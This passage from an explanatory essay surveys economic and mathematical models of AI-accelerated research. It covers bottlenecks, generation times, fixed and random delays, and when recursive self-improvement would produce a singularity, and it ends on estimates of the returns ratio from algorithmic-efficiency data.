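| More AI work improves chips | 0.05 × 5 | 0.25 |
| More AI work raises output, which pays for more chips | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| More AI work raises productivity elsewhere, which raises output and pays for more chips | 0.05 × 0.3 | 0.015 |

Growth accelerates if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1. Software research on its own would need an r above 1, but with the other loops it needs only about 0.69. Most of the difference comes from chips, because chip research has had unusually high returns. The example leaves out ordinary capital, which would strengthen both loops that run through output.

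Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a very large assumption, and the simulation does not estimate when AI systems will meet it. The simulation also extrapolates from a period of very fast progress. Jones and Tonetti use seven decades of data on the whole economy, in which machines took over tasks slowly. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the six-year result and 2060.

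Adding up loop strengths also works best for small changes. In the example, AI's weight in chip research stays at 5%, however cheap AI work becomes. If tasks are complements, that weight falls as AI work becomes abundant, so the loop weakens just when the model's results depend on it most.

### How tightly do bottlenecks limit research?

Benjamin Jones, who helped develop the 2017 model, examines this problem for a single laboratory or research field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a research team divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Tasks are complements, and σ is 0.5 in the main examples.

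When machines become slightly more productive, progress speeds up by the percentage improvement multiplied by machines' share of research spending. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so a 1% improvement in machines speeds up progress by at most about a third of a percent. Machines' share of spending falls as they improve, which reduces the effect of each further improvement, but the share rises when machines take over more tasks.

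Large improvements run into a ceiling. If m is the machines' initial share of spending and ρ is the fraction of human tasks that people continue to do, infinitely productive machines multiply the initial speed of progress by

((1 − m) · ρ)^(−1/(1−σ))

With an m of one third and a σ of 0.5, this gives the following limits.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible increase in the speed of progress |
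|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

The first row assumes that AI can improve everything machines now do. If it can improve only half of those tasks, because the rest need physical equipment, the limit is 1.44 times. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, and calculates that machines could not achieve this, however intelligent, unless they took over about half of human research tasks. Beyond that share, taking over more tasks greatly reduces how productive machines would need to be, from about 100 times as productive as now at 60% of tasks to about 10 times at 80%.

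The limits depend heavily on σ. An earlier study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the bottleneck parameter for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the median was close to a σ of 0.5. But it measured how well researchers substitute for one another within a team, not how well machines substitute for people. Jones also points out that computers have sped up regression analysis by many orders of magnitude, but economics has not sped up comparably. This is good evidence that some tasks are bottlenecks, though it comes from a time when people still had to choose the questions and interpret the answers.

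The limits will also vary between fields. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so machines might take over enough tasks to speed up progress enormously, but drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments. This difference matters for the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which fully automates software research, where a high degree of automation is most plausible, and assumes very little automation elsewhere.

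The multiples in the table apply only at the start, before progress has made research harder. With a β of 3.1, a permanent 225-fold increase in the productivity of research would eventually make A only about 5.7 times as high as otherwise. The model holds the research budget and the shares of tasks fixed, so it leaves out the feedback that drives an explosion. It can therefore show that a given set of machines would bring limited gains, but it can't rule out larger gains from the next set.

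Davidson and colleagues reply to the bottleneck argument along these lines. In their model, bottlenecks do not overturn the explosive result if task automation advances fast enough. Combining the ceiling with the research equation gives an idea of how fast that is. If the number of researchers is constant and manual tasks are the binding limit, growth speeds up only when the yearly fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over is above

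(1 − σ) · β · g / λ

With a σ of 0.5, a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1, productivity growth of 1% a year requires machines to take over more than about 1.6% of the remaining research tasks each year. At 5% growth the figure is almost 8%, and at 20% it is 31%. Automation therefore has to accelerate along with growth. This could happen if each improvement in AI widens the range of tasks it can do, as in Tadepalli's capability condition. If automation slows because the last tasks are the hardest, growth slows as well.

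In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones expects the last tasks to be automated to matter most. He argues that faster economic growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of these "weak links", which delays the large gains. If machines take over all of them, the limit these tasks impose disappears. An economy with 90% of its tasks automated and one with 95% could therefore look similar for years, even if one is heading for complete automation and the other will automate no further.

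## When each round of improvement takes time

In the equations so far, an improvement adds to research effort immediately. Ord argued in August 2026 that the actual delay largely determines whether growth can have a singularity. He therefore focuses on the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes, from one improved system to the better one it helps build.

### When a continuous equation has a singularity

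Ord begins with continuous equations of the general form

dA/dt = f(A)

where f(A) is the speed of progress at each level of A and is always positive. At that speed, climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A has a singularity at t*. If the integral is infinite, A is finite at every date.

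For the research equation under full automation, f(A) is a constant c times A^(1+λ−β). When λ is larger than β, the integral is 1/(c · (λ−β) · A₀^(λ−β)), which is the singularity date from the earlier formula. When λ equals β, the time needed to reach a level A is proportional to ln(A/A₀), so A grows exponentially and never becomes infinite at a finite date.

Doubly exponential growth, which is super-exponential but has no singularity, falls between these two cases, and no power of A produces it. The simplest rule that does is f(A) = A · ln A. A starts at e, or about 2.72, because ln 1 is zero, so A would stay at 1 if it started there. A then follows the path e^(e^t), and the time needed to reach a level A is ln(ln A), which grows without limit as A does. A reaches a million after 2.6 units of time, a 1 followed by a hundred zeros after 5.4, and a 1 followed by a million zeros after 14.6.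 If the logarithm is squared, giving f(A) = A · (ln A)², the integral from the same starting point is exactly 1, so the singularity returns.

Ord suggests that A · ln A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other's work. He admits that ordinary diminishing returns could easily destroy this pattern, so he regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as a narrow possibility in continuous equations.

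The integral also limits what we can learn from data, because it covers every level of A up to infinity and we can only observe a finite range. For example, if a measure of AI progress grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, this could be the start of a hyperbola. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which has no singularity. An elasticity of dA/dt above one, the test used by Cunningham and colleagues, shows that growth is accelerating over the range measured, which Ord counts as limited evidence for a singularity.

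### The same rule in steps

In a difference equation, A changes only at the end of each round. If a round lasts a time T, then

next A = A + T · f(A)

The earlier comparison of smooth and yearly hyperbolic growth is the case where f(A) = A², A starts at 1 and time is measured in decades, so each one-year round lasts 0.1. On the smooth path, A goes to infinity at t = 1. On the stepwise path, A is 6.1 at that point, and the next five rounds take it to 9.9, 20, 58, 398 and, at t = 1.5, about 16,000. After that, its number of digits roughly doubles with each round, but A stays finite.

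No choice of f can produce a singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Even if f(A) is e^A, which makes A grow as a tower of exponentials that gains a level every round, A is still finite at every date.

How different the stepwise path looks depends on the length of the rounds.

| Length of each round | A at t = 1 | Time at which A passes 10,000 |
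|---|---|---|
| No rounds (continuous) | no value | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | about 190 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | about 30 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

With rounds of 0.001, growth no longer becomes infinite, but almost all of the explosion remains. Ord compares this to the feedback howl between a microphone and its loudspeaker. The sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up again, so the volume rises in steps. At a distance of 30 metres each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and at ordinary distances the steps are too short to hear. Rounds of AI research can last months or years, so their steps are harder to ignore.

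### Rounds that get shorter

Generation times need not stay constant, because better AI might also complete each round faster. Ord proves that A then has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- A grows without limit as the number of rounds increases

Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if the generation time approaches zero fast enough. Suppose the first round takes a year and the nth takes 1/n years. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The total grows slowly but without limit, because rounds three and four take more than half a year, as do the next four rounds, the next eight and so on. So only finitely many rounds finish before any given date.

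If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, like the doublings on a hyperbolic path, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. The total is still finite if the rounds shorten more slowly. If each is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many fit into ten years.

If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, even small improvements in A can produce a singularity. Adding 1 per round is enough, and so is adding 1/n in the nth round. Ord explains this using the slope of the curve, which is the rise in A divided by the time it takes. A singularity requires the slope to become infinite, and in a stepwise model this happens because the time per round shrinks to zero. A larger rise per round cannot substitute for that shrinking time.

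He illustrates how sharp the condition is with two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity, which comes after about a century. But if both start at A = 1, A grows to more than 600 digits in just over two years in the first loop, while it takes about 63 years to reach 100 in the second. Whether a model has a singularity can therefore be a very poor guide to how fast technology improves over any period that people care about.

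Ord also describes an early model in which progress accelerates only because each round is shorter than the last. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the singularity comes after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed need not double each time. A singularity still occurs if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Both models leave out the time needed to build new chips and assume that each improvement is as easy to find as the last.

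Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. In the example with rounds of 0.1, A rises 41-fold between t = 1.4 and t = 1.5. This is more than five doublings, so the doubling time is below 0.02, although each round still takes 0.1. A falling doubling time therefore indicates accelerating growth, but not necessarily shorter rounds. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI developers to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

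### If generation time has a floor

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times, the time each round of improvement takes, can approach zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving a main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. But the quickest rounds also have the least to improve. An AI system that keeps rewriting the software around its model would probably make some gains and then stop unless the model also improved.

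If the generation time falls to a minimum and stays there, the path depends on what each round achieves. A fixed increment per round makes A rise in a straight line, and a fixed percentage makes it rise exponentially. Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible and expects growth to go through several phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
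3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially at a much higher rate.
4. A approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a stop.

For example, suppose each round raises A by 50%, and automation shortens the round from a year to a month. A goes from growing 50% a year to growing about 130-fold a year. Growth accelerates only while the rounds are getting shorter. Because the growth rate has an upper limit, growth is not super-exponential in the strict sense, even if it looks that way for a while.

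The third phase assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain. In the research equation, if rounds have a fixed length and computing power is constant, the percentage gain per round is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it stays the same only if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Growth then keeps accelerating even once generation time has reached its minimum, and only a ceiling or rising difficulty stops it. Ord acknowledges that other gains per round are possible.

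The ceiling could also be lower than discussions of an intelligence explosion tend to assume. Ord lists constraints that might stop progress well before AI reaches the limits of intelligence, such as the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, a lack of training data in some subjects, or some weakness in the system that started the process.

### A fixed delay in the research equation

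In Ord's main model, A rises in steps. Li and colleagues (October 2026) keep progress continuous but delay its effect. Deployment takes a time D, so research effort depends on the technology that existed D ago, while the difficulty of the next discovery depends on today's technology:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · A(t−D)^λ

The constant c includes computing power. Writing B for A^β turns this into

dB/dt = βc · B(t−D)^r

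The present level of technology no longer appears on the right-hand side. If D is three months, the systems that will do research over the next three months already exist or are waiting for deployment, and their output is finite. B is therefore finite at the end of the quarter, so the amount of research in the next quarter is finite too, and so on. A is finite at every date, whatever r is. Li and colleagues prove that this also holds if improvements arrive at random times.

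The same equation gives the long-run growth rate. When r is above 1, growth eventually becomes so fast that almost all of B comes from the most recent period. B is then roughly proportional to its value one period earlier raised to the power r, so log A grows by a factor of about r in each period D, and A grows doubly exponentially. With a D of three months and an r of 1.386, log A eventually doubles every 6.4 months.

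In the earlier example, λ is 1.40, β is 1.01 and efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Adding a three-month delay gives the following levels of A, assuming efficiency was already growing at its initial rate during the three months before the start.

| Months | A without a delay | A with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 26 | 12 |
| 15 | 380 | 28 |
| 16.5 | 186,000 | 46 |
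| 24 | no value | 1,300 |

A thousandfold gain takes 23.5 months instead of 15.5. If efficiency had been constant during the previous three months, as Li and colleagues assume in their illustration, it would take almost 33 months. Growth also approaches its long-run pattern slowly. Around month 24, log A is growing by a factor of about 1.27 every three months, still below the long-run factor of 1.386.

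*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies a more general equation in which the strength of the feedback and the difficulty of research can change as AI improves. The paper's central quantity is a "reproduction number", the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If λ and β are constant, the general equation reduces to the delayed equation above, and the reproduction number is r.

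In Burtsev's model, a delay makes growth accelerate more slowly above the threshold, but the threshold is still a reproduction number of 1. In the example, suppose a lucky discovery puts A slightly ahead of its expected path. This percentage lead initially grows by about 6.0% a month without a delay and 3.7% a month with a three-month delay. A larger research budget can raise the rate with a delay, but never above (ln r)/D, or 10.9% a month. Near that limit, only shorter development cycles would help. Acceleration may also be hard to see at first, because it is slow just above the threshold with or without a delay.

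The proof by Li and colleagues requires the whole research workforce to wait for improvements, and they note that it does not cover systems that also have a channel with no delay. If a tenth of the workforce could use each improvement immediately, research effort would always be at least a tenth of what it would be without a delay, and there would again be a singularity whenever r is above 1. But if that tenth had to wait even an hour, A would again be finite at every date. Whether a singularity exists therefore depends on the shortest delay in the system, even if most of the gains are delayed much longer. The delay that applies to most of the gains is likely to matter more for the speed of progress over a year or two.

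### The time needed to retrain AI systems

Developers can add some software improvements to an existing model, such as better prompting or cheaper ways of running it. Other improvements require training a new model, which takes about three months for a leading one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of progress after AI has taken over AI research, but would not stop it.

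The argument starts from an estimate that software efficiency must double about five times for the pace of progress to double (λ − β = 0.2). With retraining, the pace of the whole cycle doubles only if training also takes half as long. A developer can halve training time by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good system with half the computing power, instead of a better system with the same amount. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

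The effect is larger when acceleration would otherwise be fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. For the λ − β of 0.39 in the example above, retraining raises the requirement from 2.6 doublings to 3.6, so acceleration takes 39% longer.

This result is compatible with Ord's theorem because training gets shorter each time progress speeds up, so the training times add up to a finite total. Forethought and Ord disagree about whether training can keep getting shorter. Forethought assumes that developers can divide the work among chips well enough to shorten the runs, and warns that retraining could otherwise slow progress much more. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

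On Forethought's numbers, the minimum training time might not matter for a long time. Training would shrink from three months to a week only once the pace of progress had risen roughly 13-fold, and by then efficiency would have risen more than four-million-fold. Efficiency could easily reach its limit before that. But a minimum of two months would start to matter almost immediately.

Forethought also models what happens if automation comes suddenly, before developers have time to shorten their training runs. Software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. After a first training run, half the computing power goes to research and half to further training of the same system. The table shows how many months software efficiency takes to reach infinity in the model.

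| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With a 30-day initial run | With a 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining now makes the process two to three and a half times as long, instead of 20% longer. Most of the difference comes from how long training runs are at the start. If automation is gradual, they have already become much shorter by the time progress is ten times as fast. If it is sudden, the initial run is still long, and adding much to it takes months of further training, which slows the whole process. Forethought concludes that the process is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have shrunk to a month or less beforehand, or improvements that need no retraining are large.

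The model still reaches infinity because it contains no fixed wait. Training is continuous, and each day of it immediately makes the system slightly better at research. If the model assumed that developers had to train each new system from scratch and could not use it until the run was over, it would be much closer to the one by Li and colleagues. The 20% estimate has a different weakness because it treats research and training as separate steps. In practice, developers continue their research while a model is training, so the delay may slow progress less than the estimate suggests.

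### Fast growth without a singularity

An obvious reply to the theorems is that hardly any modellers expected a singularity anyway. Someone who uses a continuous equation can accept that delays rule one out and still expect a long period of accelerating progress, which may matter just as much.

Burtsev's simulations support this reply. They use a fixed delay of half a year and two illustrative thresholds, a lower one for artificial general intelligence (broad competence across important tasks) and a higher one for superintelligence. Getting from the lower threshold to the higher one takes 72 years without feedback from AI to AI research, but only 0.45 years with the strongest feedback that Burtsev considers. The transition can be shorter than the delay because earlier improvements keep taking effect while recent ones are held back. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and Burtsev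 chose values to illustrate different kinds of growth, so the simulations show only that a fixed delay is compatible with a very fast transition.

Ord agrees that progress could be dangerously fast without a singularity. He points out that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

The reply works less well for dates. A continuous equation can be badly wrong long before it reaches infinity. With the three-month delay, the level of A after 16.5 months is 46, and without it the level is 186,000. This matters for results such as the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which reaches a singularity within six years. Any minimum delay in the feedback would remove the singularity, but it is more useful to ask how far technology would have advanced by the sixth year, which depends on how long it takes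 to train systems and build chips.

The example also supports the earlier rule of thumb that rounds must be short compared with the doubling time. Without a delay, the doubling time falls below three months just before month 6. Until then, the three-month delay makes little difference to A. By month 12, A is less than half of what it would be without the delay, and by month 15 it is less than a tenth.

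## When improvements arrive at random times

The delays considered so far had a fixed length. Research also depends on luck, so the wait for the next improvement varies even if effort stays the same. In Li and colleagues' main model, improvements arrive at random, as in the quality-ladder model, but more often as technology advances, because AI systems do the research.

### The random-arrival model

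A stands for the quality of AI software, and it stays constant between improvements. At any level of A, the chance that the next improvement arrives in a short interval dt is

κ · A^(λ−β) · dt

The average wait is therefore 1/(κ · A^(λ−β)). The exponent λ−β also appears in the growth-rate equation under full automation. When it is positive, better software shortens the wait. The constant κ includes computing power, which does not change.

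Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h and takes effect immediately. In the simplest version, h is constant, and each improvement multiplies the average wait for the next one by (1 + h)^−(λ−β). If every improvement doubles A and λ−β is 0.39, this factor is 2^−0.39, or 0.763. An average wait of 4.5 months would fall to 3.4 months after one improvement, then to 2.6 and 2.0.

### The continuous equation as a limit

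Suppose that improvements get smaller but arrive more often, so that κ equals c/h for some constant c. At level A, the average wait is h/(c · A^(λ−β)), and the improvement at the end of it raises A by hA. Dividing the rise by the wait gives an average speed of

c · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the continuous research equation with research fully automated. The sum of the average waits between two levels of A approximates the integral that gives the time between those levels in the continuous equation, and the approximation becomes exact as h shrinks to zero.

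The randomness also disappears as improvements become smaller and more frequent. The standard deviation of a single wait equals its average, so if one improvement doubles A, the doubling time is very uncertain. If the doubling takes 70 improvements of about 1% each, the standard deviation falls to roughly 12% of the average doubling time. Economies with many products grow smoothly because innovations in different products average out, but here there is only one technology, so the averaging happens over successive improvements to it.

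### Randomness does not move the threshold

The main theorem is that A has a singularity with probability 1 if r is above 1, and with probability 0 otherwise. The threshold is the same as in the continuous equation.

When r is above 1, the average waits shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite. Because the average total is finite, the actual total is also finite with probability 1. When r is exactly 1, the average wait stays the same, and when r is below 1, it grows, so in both cases infinitely many waits add up to an infinite total. Luck can change the date of a singularity but not whether one happens, because a run of unusually short waits cannot last forever.

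The theorem also holds if improvements vary randomly in size, provided that each size is drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution of positive values. But if a physical limit stops the arrival rate from rising once A is high enough, there is no singularity.

An earlier model gave a similar result for the world economy. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a random growth equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output in his model can fall as well as rise, which he hoped would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The downward shocks make almost no difference, because in the fitted model a world that starts in 10,000 BCE still has only a 1 in 100 million chance of never reaching a singularity. The date varies enormously. Output becomes infinite before 3000 BCE in one simulated history and is still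 finite in 5000 CE in others. Starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

### Why fixed cycles give a different answer

This is consistent with the finding that a stepwise process with fixed intervals can never have a singularity. Ord shows that a stepwise process can have one if its intervals shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. This holds whether or not the intervals are random. The intervals shrink fast enough in the random model with r above 1, but a fixed cycle or a fixed deployment delay prevents this shrinking.

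The models therefore differ in how short they assume the intervals can get. If each improvement doubles A, the average wait falls to about nine days after 10 doublings, 15 hours after 20 and one hour after 30. More AI researchers might find improvements this quickly, but testing them and putting them to use also takes time, which the model leaves out.

A lower limit on the average wait would remove the singularity, and its other effects would depend on how long that minimum wait is. If the minimum were a week, it would take effect only after about 11 doublings, and the expected path would stay the same for the first 18 months. After that, A would double about once a week. If the minimum were three months, it would already affect the third doubling.

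### The distribution of dates

For improvements that double A, the average date of the singularity is

4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19.0 months

The 5th percentile is 9.7 months and the 95th is 31.9 months. The standard deviation is about 7 months. The first three doublings account for 80% of the variance because later waits are too short to add much.

The range depends heavily on the size of improvements. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for four sizes. In each row, the logarithm of A initially rises by an average of 0.154 a month, which corresponds to A doubling every 4.5 months.

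| Each improvement multiplies A by | First expected wait | Average date | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance of a singularity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 1.1 | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

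Larger improvements make the average date later, but they also make a very early date more likely. A process that needs only a few lucky discoveries can get all of them quickly, whereas one that needs hundreds cannot be lucky every time. (The probabilities in the last column depend on holding the initial average growth of log A constant across the rows.)

The date is even less predictable when improvements differ in size. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average date and expected wait for the first improvement, the date varies least when all improvements are the same size. They also solve an example in which most improvements are modest and a few are huge. If we choose its parameters to match the doubling case, half of all improvements multiply A by less than 1.74 and about one in 18 multiplies it by more than 10. The standard deviation of the date then rises from 7 months to 9.

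### What "doubling time" means here

The singularity arrives at 16.65 months in the continuous equation and at an average of 19.0 months with random doublings. The difference comes from using "doubling time" in two senses, not from the randomness.

In the continuous equation, the 4.5 months sets only the initial growth rate, and A doubles after 3.94 months. In the random model, A is constant until the first improvement arrives, so the first doubling can't speed up partway through and takes the full 4.5 months on average. The gap disappears if the first doubling also takes 4.5 months in the continuous equation.

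Chan and colleagues give roughly 17 months for a tenfold acceleration, which they get by adding up nine doublings, each about 0.76 times as long as the one before. This figure can also be read as an average, since the expected time of the ninth doubling in the random model is 17.3 months.

A third meaning gives an even earlier date. If doublings arrive at a rate of one per 4.5 months, the expected level of A initially rises at a rate of 22% per month, while the expected logarithm of A rises by 0.154 per month. These rates differ in the same way as γ − 1 and ln γ in the quality-ladder model, and the gap is large when steps are large. A continuous equation with the 22% rate reaches its singularity after 11.5 months. The same random process can therefore correspond to a smooth path that ends after 11.5, 16.65 or 19.0 months, depending on which average the modeller matches. Anyone who bases a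 forecast on a doubling time taken from data needs to specify which of these they mean.

### Why the forecast does not sharpen

As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same relative to the time remaining, even for someone who knows all the parameters exactly.

After any improvement, the remaining process is a faster copy of the whole process. If the current expected wait is m, the next ones are 0.763m, 0.582m and so on, as at the start. The remaining time therefore always averages 4.22m, with a 5th percentile of 2.15m and a 95th of 7.10m. At the start, m is 4.5 months, so the range between those percentiles is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Once m has fallen to one month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months, which is narrower, but its upper end is still 3.3 times its lower end.

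Exponential waits are memoryless, so after three months without an improvement, the expected wait for the next one is as long as it was at the start. Each day without an improvement therefore moves the forecast date one day later. When the improvement arrives, the forecast date moves earlier by exactly m, because the average remaining time falls from 4.22m to 3.22m. In the example, the first doubling brings the forecast date forward by four and a half months.

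Li and colleagues use this result to work out when preparations would have to begin. If a response takes twelve months and must be ready before the singularity with 95% probability, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it is already too late for that level of confidence. This is a good reason to tie plans to the current pace of progress instead of a calendar date, although a real plan would have to be ready by the time AI reaches some dangerous level of capability, rather than by the singularity.

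Uncertainty about the parameters is a separate and probably bigger problem. Collecting data can reduce this uncertainty, but not the randomness of future waits. If λ−β might be anywhere near zero, the possible dates extend extremely far, because halving a small λ−β roughly doubles an already long wait, as in the continuous equation. Li and colleagues prove that, in that case, the chance of waiting longer than a time t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The average wait is therefore infinite, even assuming that r is above 1 and a singularity is certain.

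They illustrate this with a distribution for r that puts 90% of the probability between 0.73 and 2.09. If r is above 1, the median time to the singularity is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. If r were known to be 1.386 and each improvement doubled A, the chance of waiting more than five years would be only about 1 in 7,000. Random arrivals can easily make the difference between a wait of one year and a wait of two, but they cannot account for a delay of decades.

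### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell that improvements are arriving faster and faster. The observer sees the first n waits, then decides once whether the average wait is constant (r = 1) or each wait is on average shorter than the last by a known factor. The observer also knows the initial average wait, and the chance of error must be at most 5% whichever hypothesis is true.

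The first wait contains no information, because its average is the same under both hypotheses. The averages then move apart with each improvement. Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate, which is (λ−β) · ln(1 + h). After k improvements, the two arrival rates differ by kℓ in logarithms, and the evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to the square of that difference. Over n waits, the evidence adds up to something proportional to ℓ² · n³. The number of waits needed is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), and for small improvements the exact formula is

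n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where z is 1.645 for an error level of 5%. For improvements that double A, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.693, or 0.270. The arithmetic is then 3.19/0.418 = 7.6, or eight doublings after rounding up. By the same arithmetic, the eighth doubling comes after 16.8 of the expected 19.0 months, when A is already 256 times its initial level.

Eight waits are slightly too few, because the formula is only approximate for steps this large. Li and colleagues calculate exact error probabilities of 6.4% with eight waits and 3.3% with nine, so the observer needs nine. The table gives their exact results.

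| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Rise in A by then | Expected time elapsed | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer can detect acceleration with most of the time still left. If each improvement is a doubling, the test gives a result when progress is about ten times as fast as at the start.

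The test assumes that the observer knows both the initial arrival rate and the strength of the acceleration. If the initial rate were unknown, Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that about 1.6 times as many improvements would be necessary, or about 14 doublings instead of nine. If the strength of the acceleration were also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would guarantee a low error rate. The 5% also applies only to a single decision, so someone who repeated the test after every improvement would raise more false alarms.

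In practice, observers see model releases, experiments and papers rather than effective improvements, and some of these turn out to be wrong. Li and colleagues mention 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, three of which were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. But real observers also have information that the test leaves out. Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast their systems are improving and how they divide their research spending. Such reports could reveal a strengthening feedback loop before its effect on the timing of improvements became statistically clear. They would also help with the test, because a company can record small improvements that outsiders only see bundled into a release.

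### How far to trust the dates

Li and colleagues present their dates as illustrations of the theorems, not as forecasts of AI development. The size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in data, and raising it from 1% to a doubling widens the 5th to 95th percentile range from about two months to 22. The model also holds λ−β constant and leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

The random waits are a strong assumption. With an average wait of 4.5 months, the first doubling has a 20% chance of arriving within a month and a 7% chance of taking more than a year. That much variation could be reasonable for a single unexpected discovery, but a new generation of AI systems requires a long series of steps, including a training run of fairly predictable length. Its timing would probably be more regular, and the range of dates narrower.

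Assuming that improvements arrive independently probably errs in the other direction, by making the range of outcomes too narrow. One new method can make several others possible, and a chip shortage can slow every project at once, so short waits would come in runs, as would long ones. Roodman found such runs in the history of world output. His model assumes independent shocks, but output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions from earlier data, and all four observations since 1990 were low.

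Every improvement in the model is permanent and positive. A discovery that later fails, or a safety problem that forces developers to withdraw a system, would lower A and lengthen the next wait. The theorem that r = 1 is the exact threshold does not cover such setbacks.

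## What current estimates imply

The dates in the last few sections depend mostly on whether λ is larger than β, and by how much. Researchers have tried to estimate this from the history of computer chess, computer vision and language models. Most of their central estimates of the returns ratio, r, are close to 1 or somewhat above it, but the ranges usually extend well below 1. In this section, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, except in the final part on economy-wide productivity.

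### Estimating r from two growth rates

On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, apply this to OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They express growth in logarithms, so a growth rate of 1.1 a year means roughly a tripling. Algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, OpenAI's spending on computing power by 1.3 and its staff by 0.85. About two thirds of its research money went on computing power, so computing power gets a weight of 0.67. Research effort therefore grew by

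0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill consider any weight from 0.59 to 0.75 plausible, and r falls only from 0.99 to 0.93 across that range. r depends far more on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of that growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same research effort, r would be 0.35 at the lowest estimate and 2.0 at the highest.

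The newest estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, whose author, Karthik Tadepalli, pools four measurements of efficiency growth:

- 1.17 a year, from the falling price of running openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions
- 0.99 a year, from the computing power needed to train 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023
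- 0.92 a year, from image recognition
- 0.09 a year, from experiments that count only the improvements that work equally well at every scale

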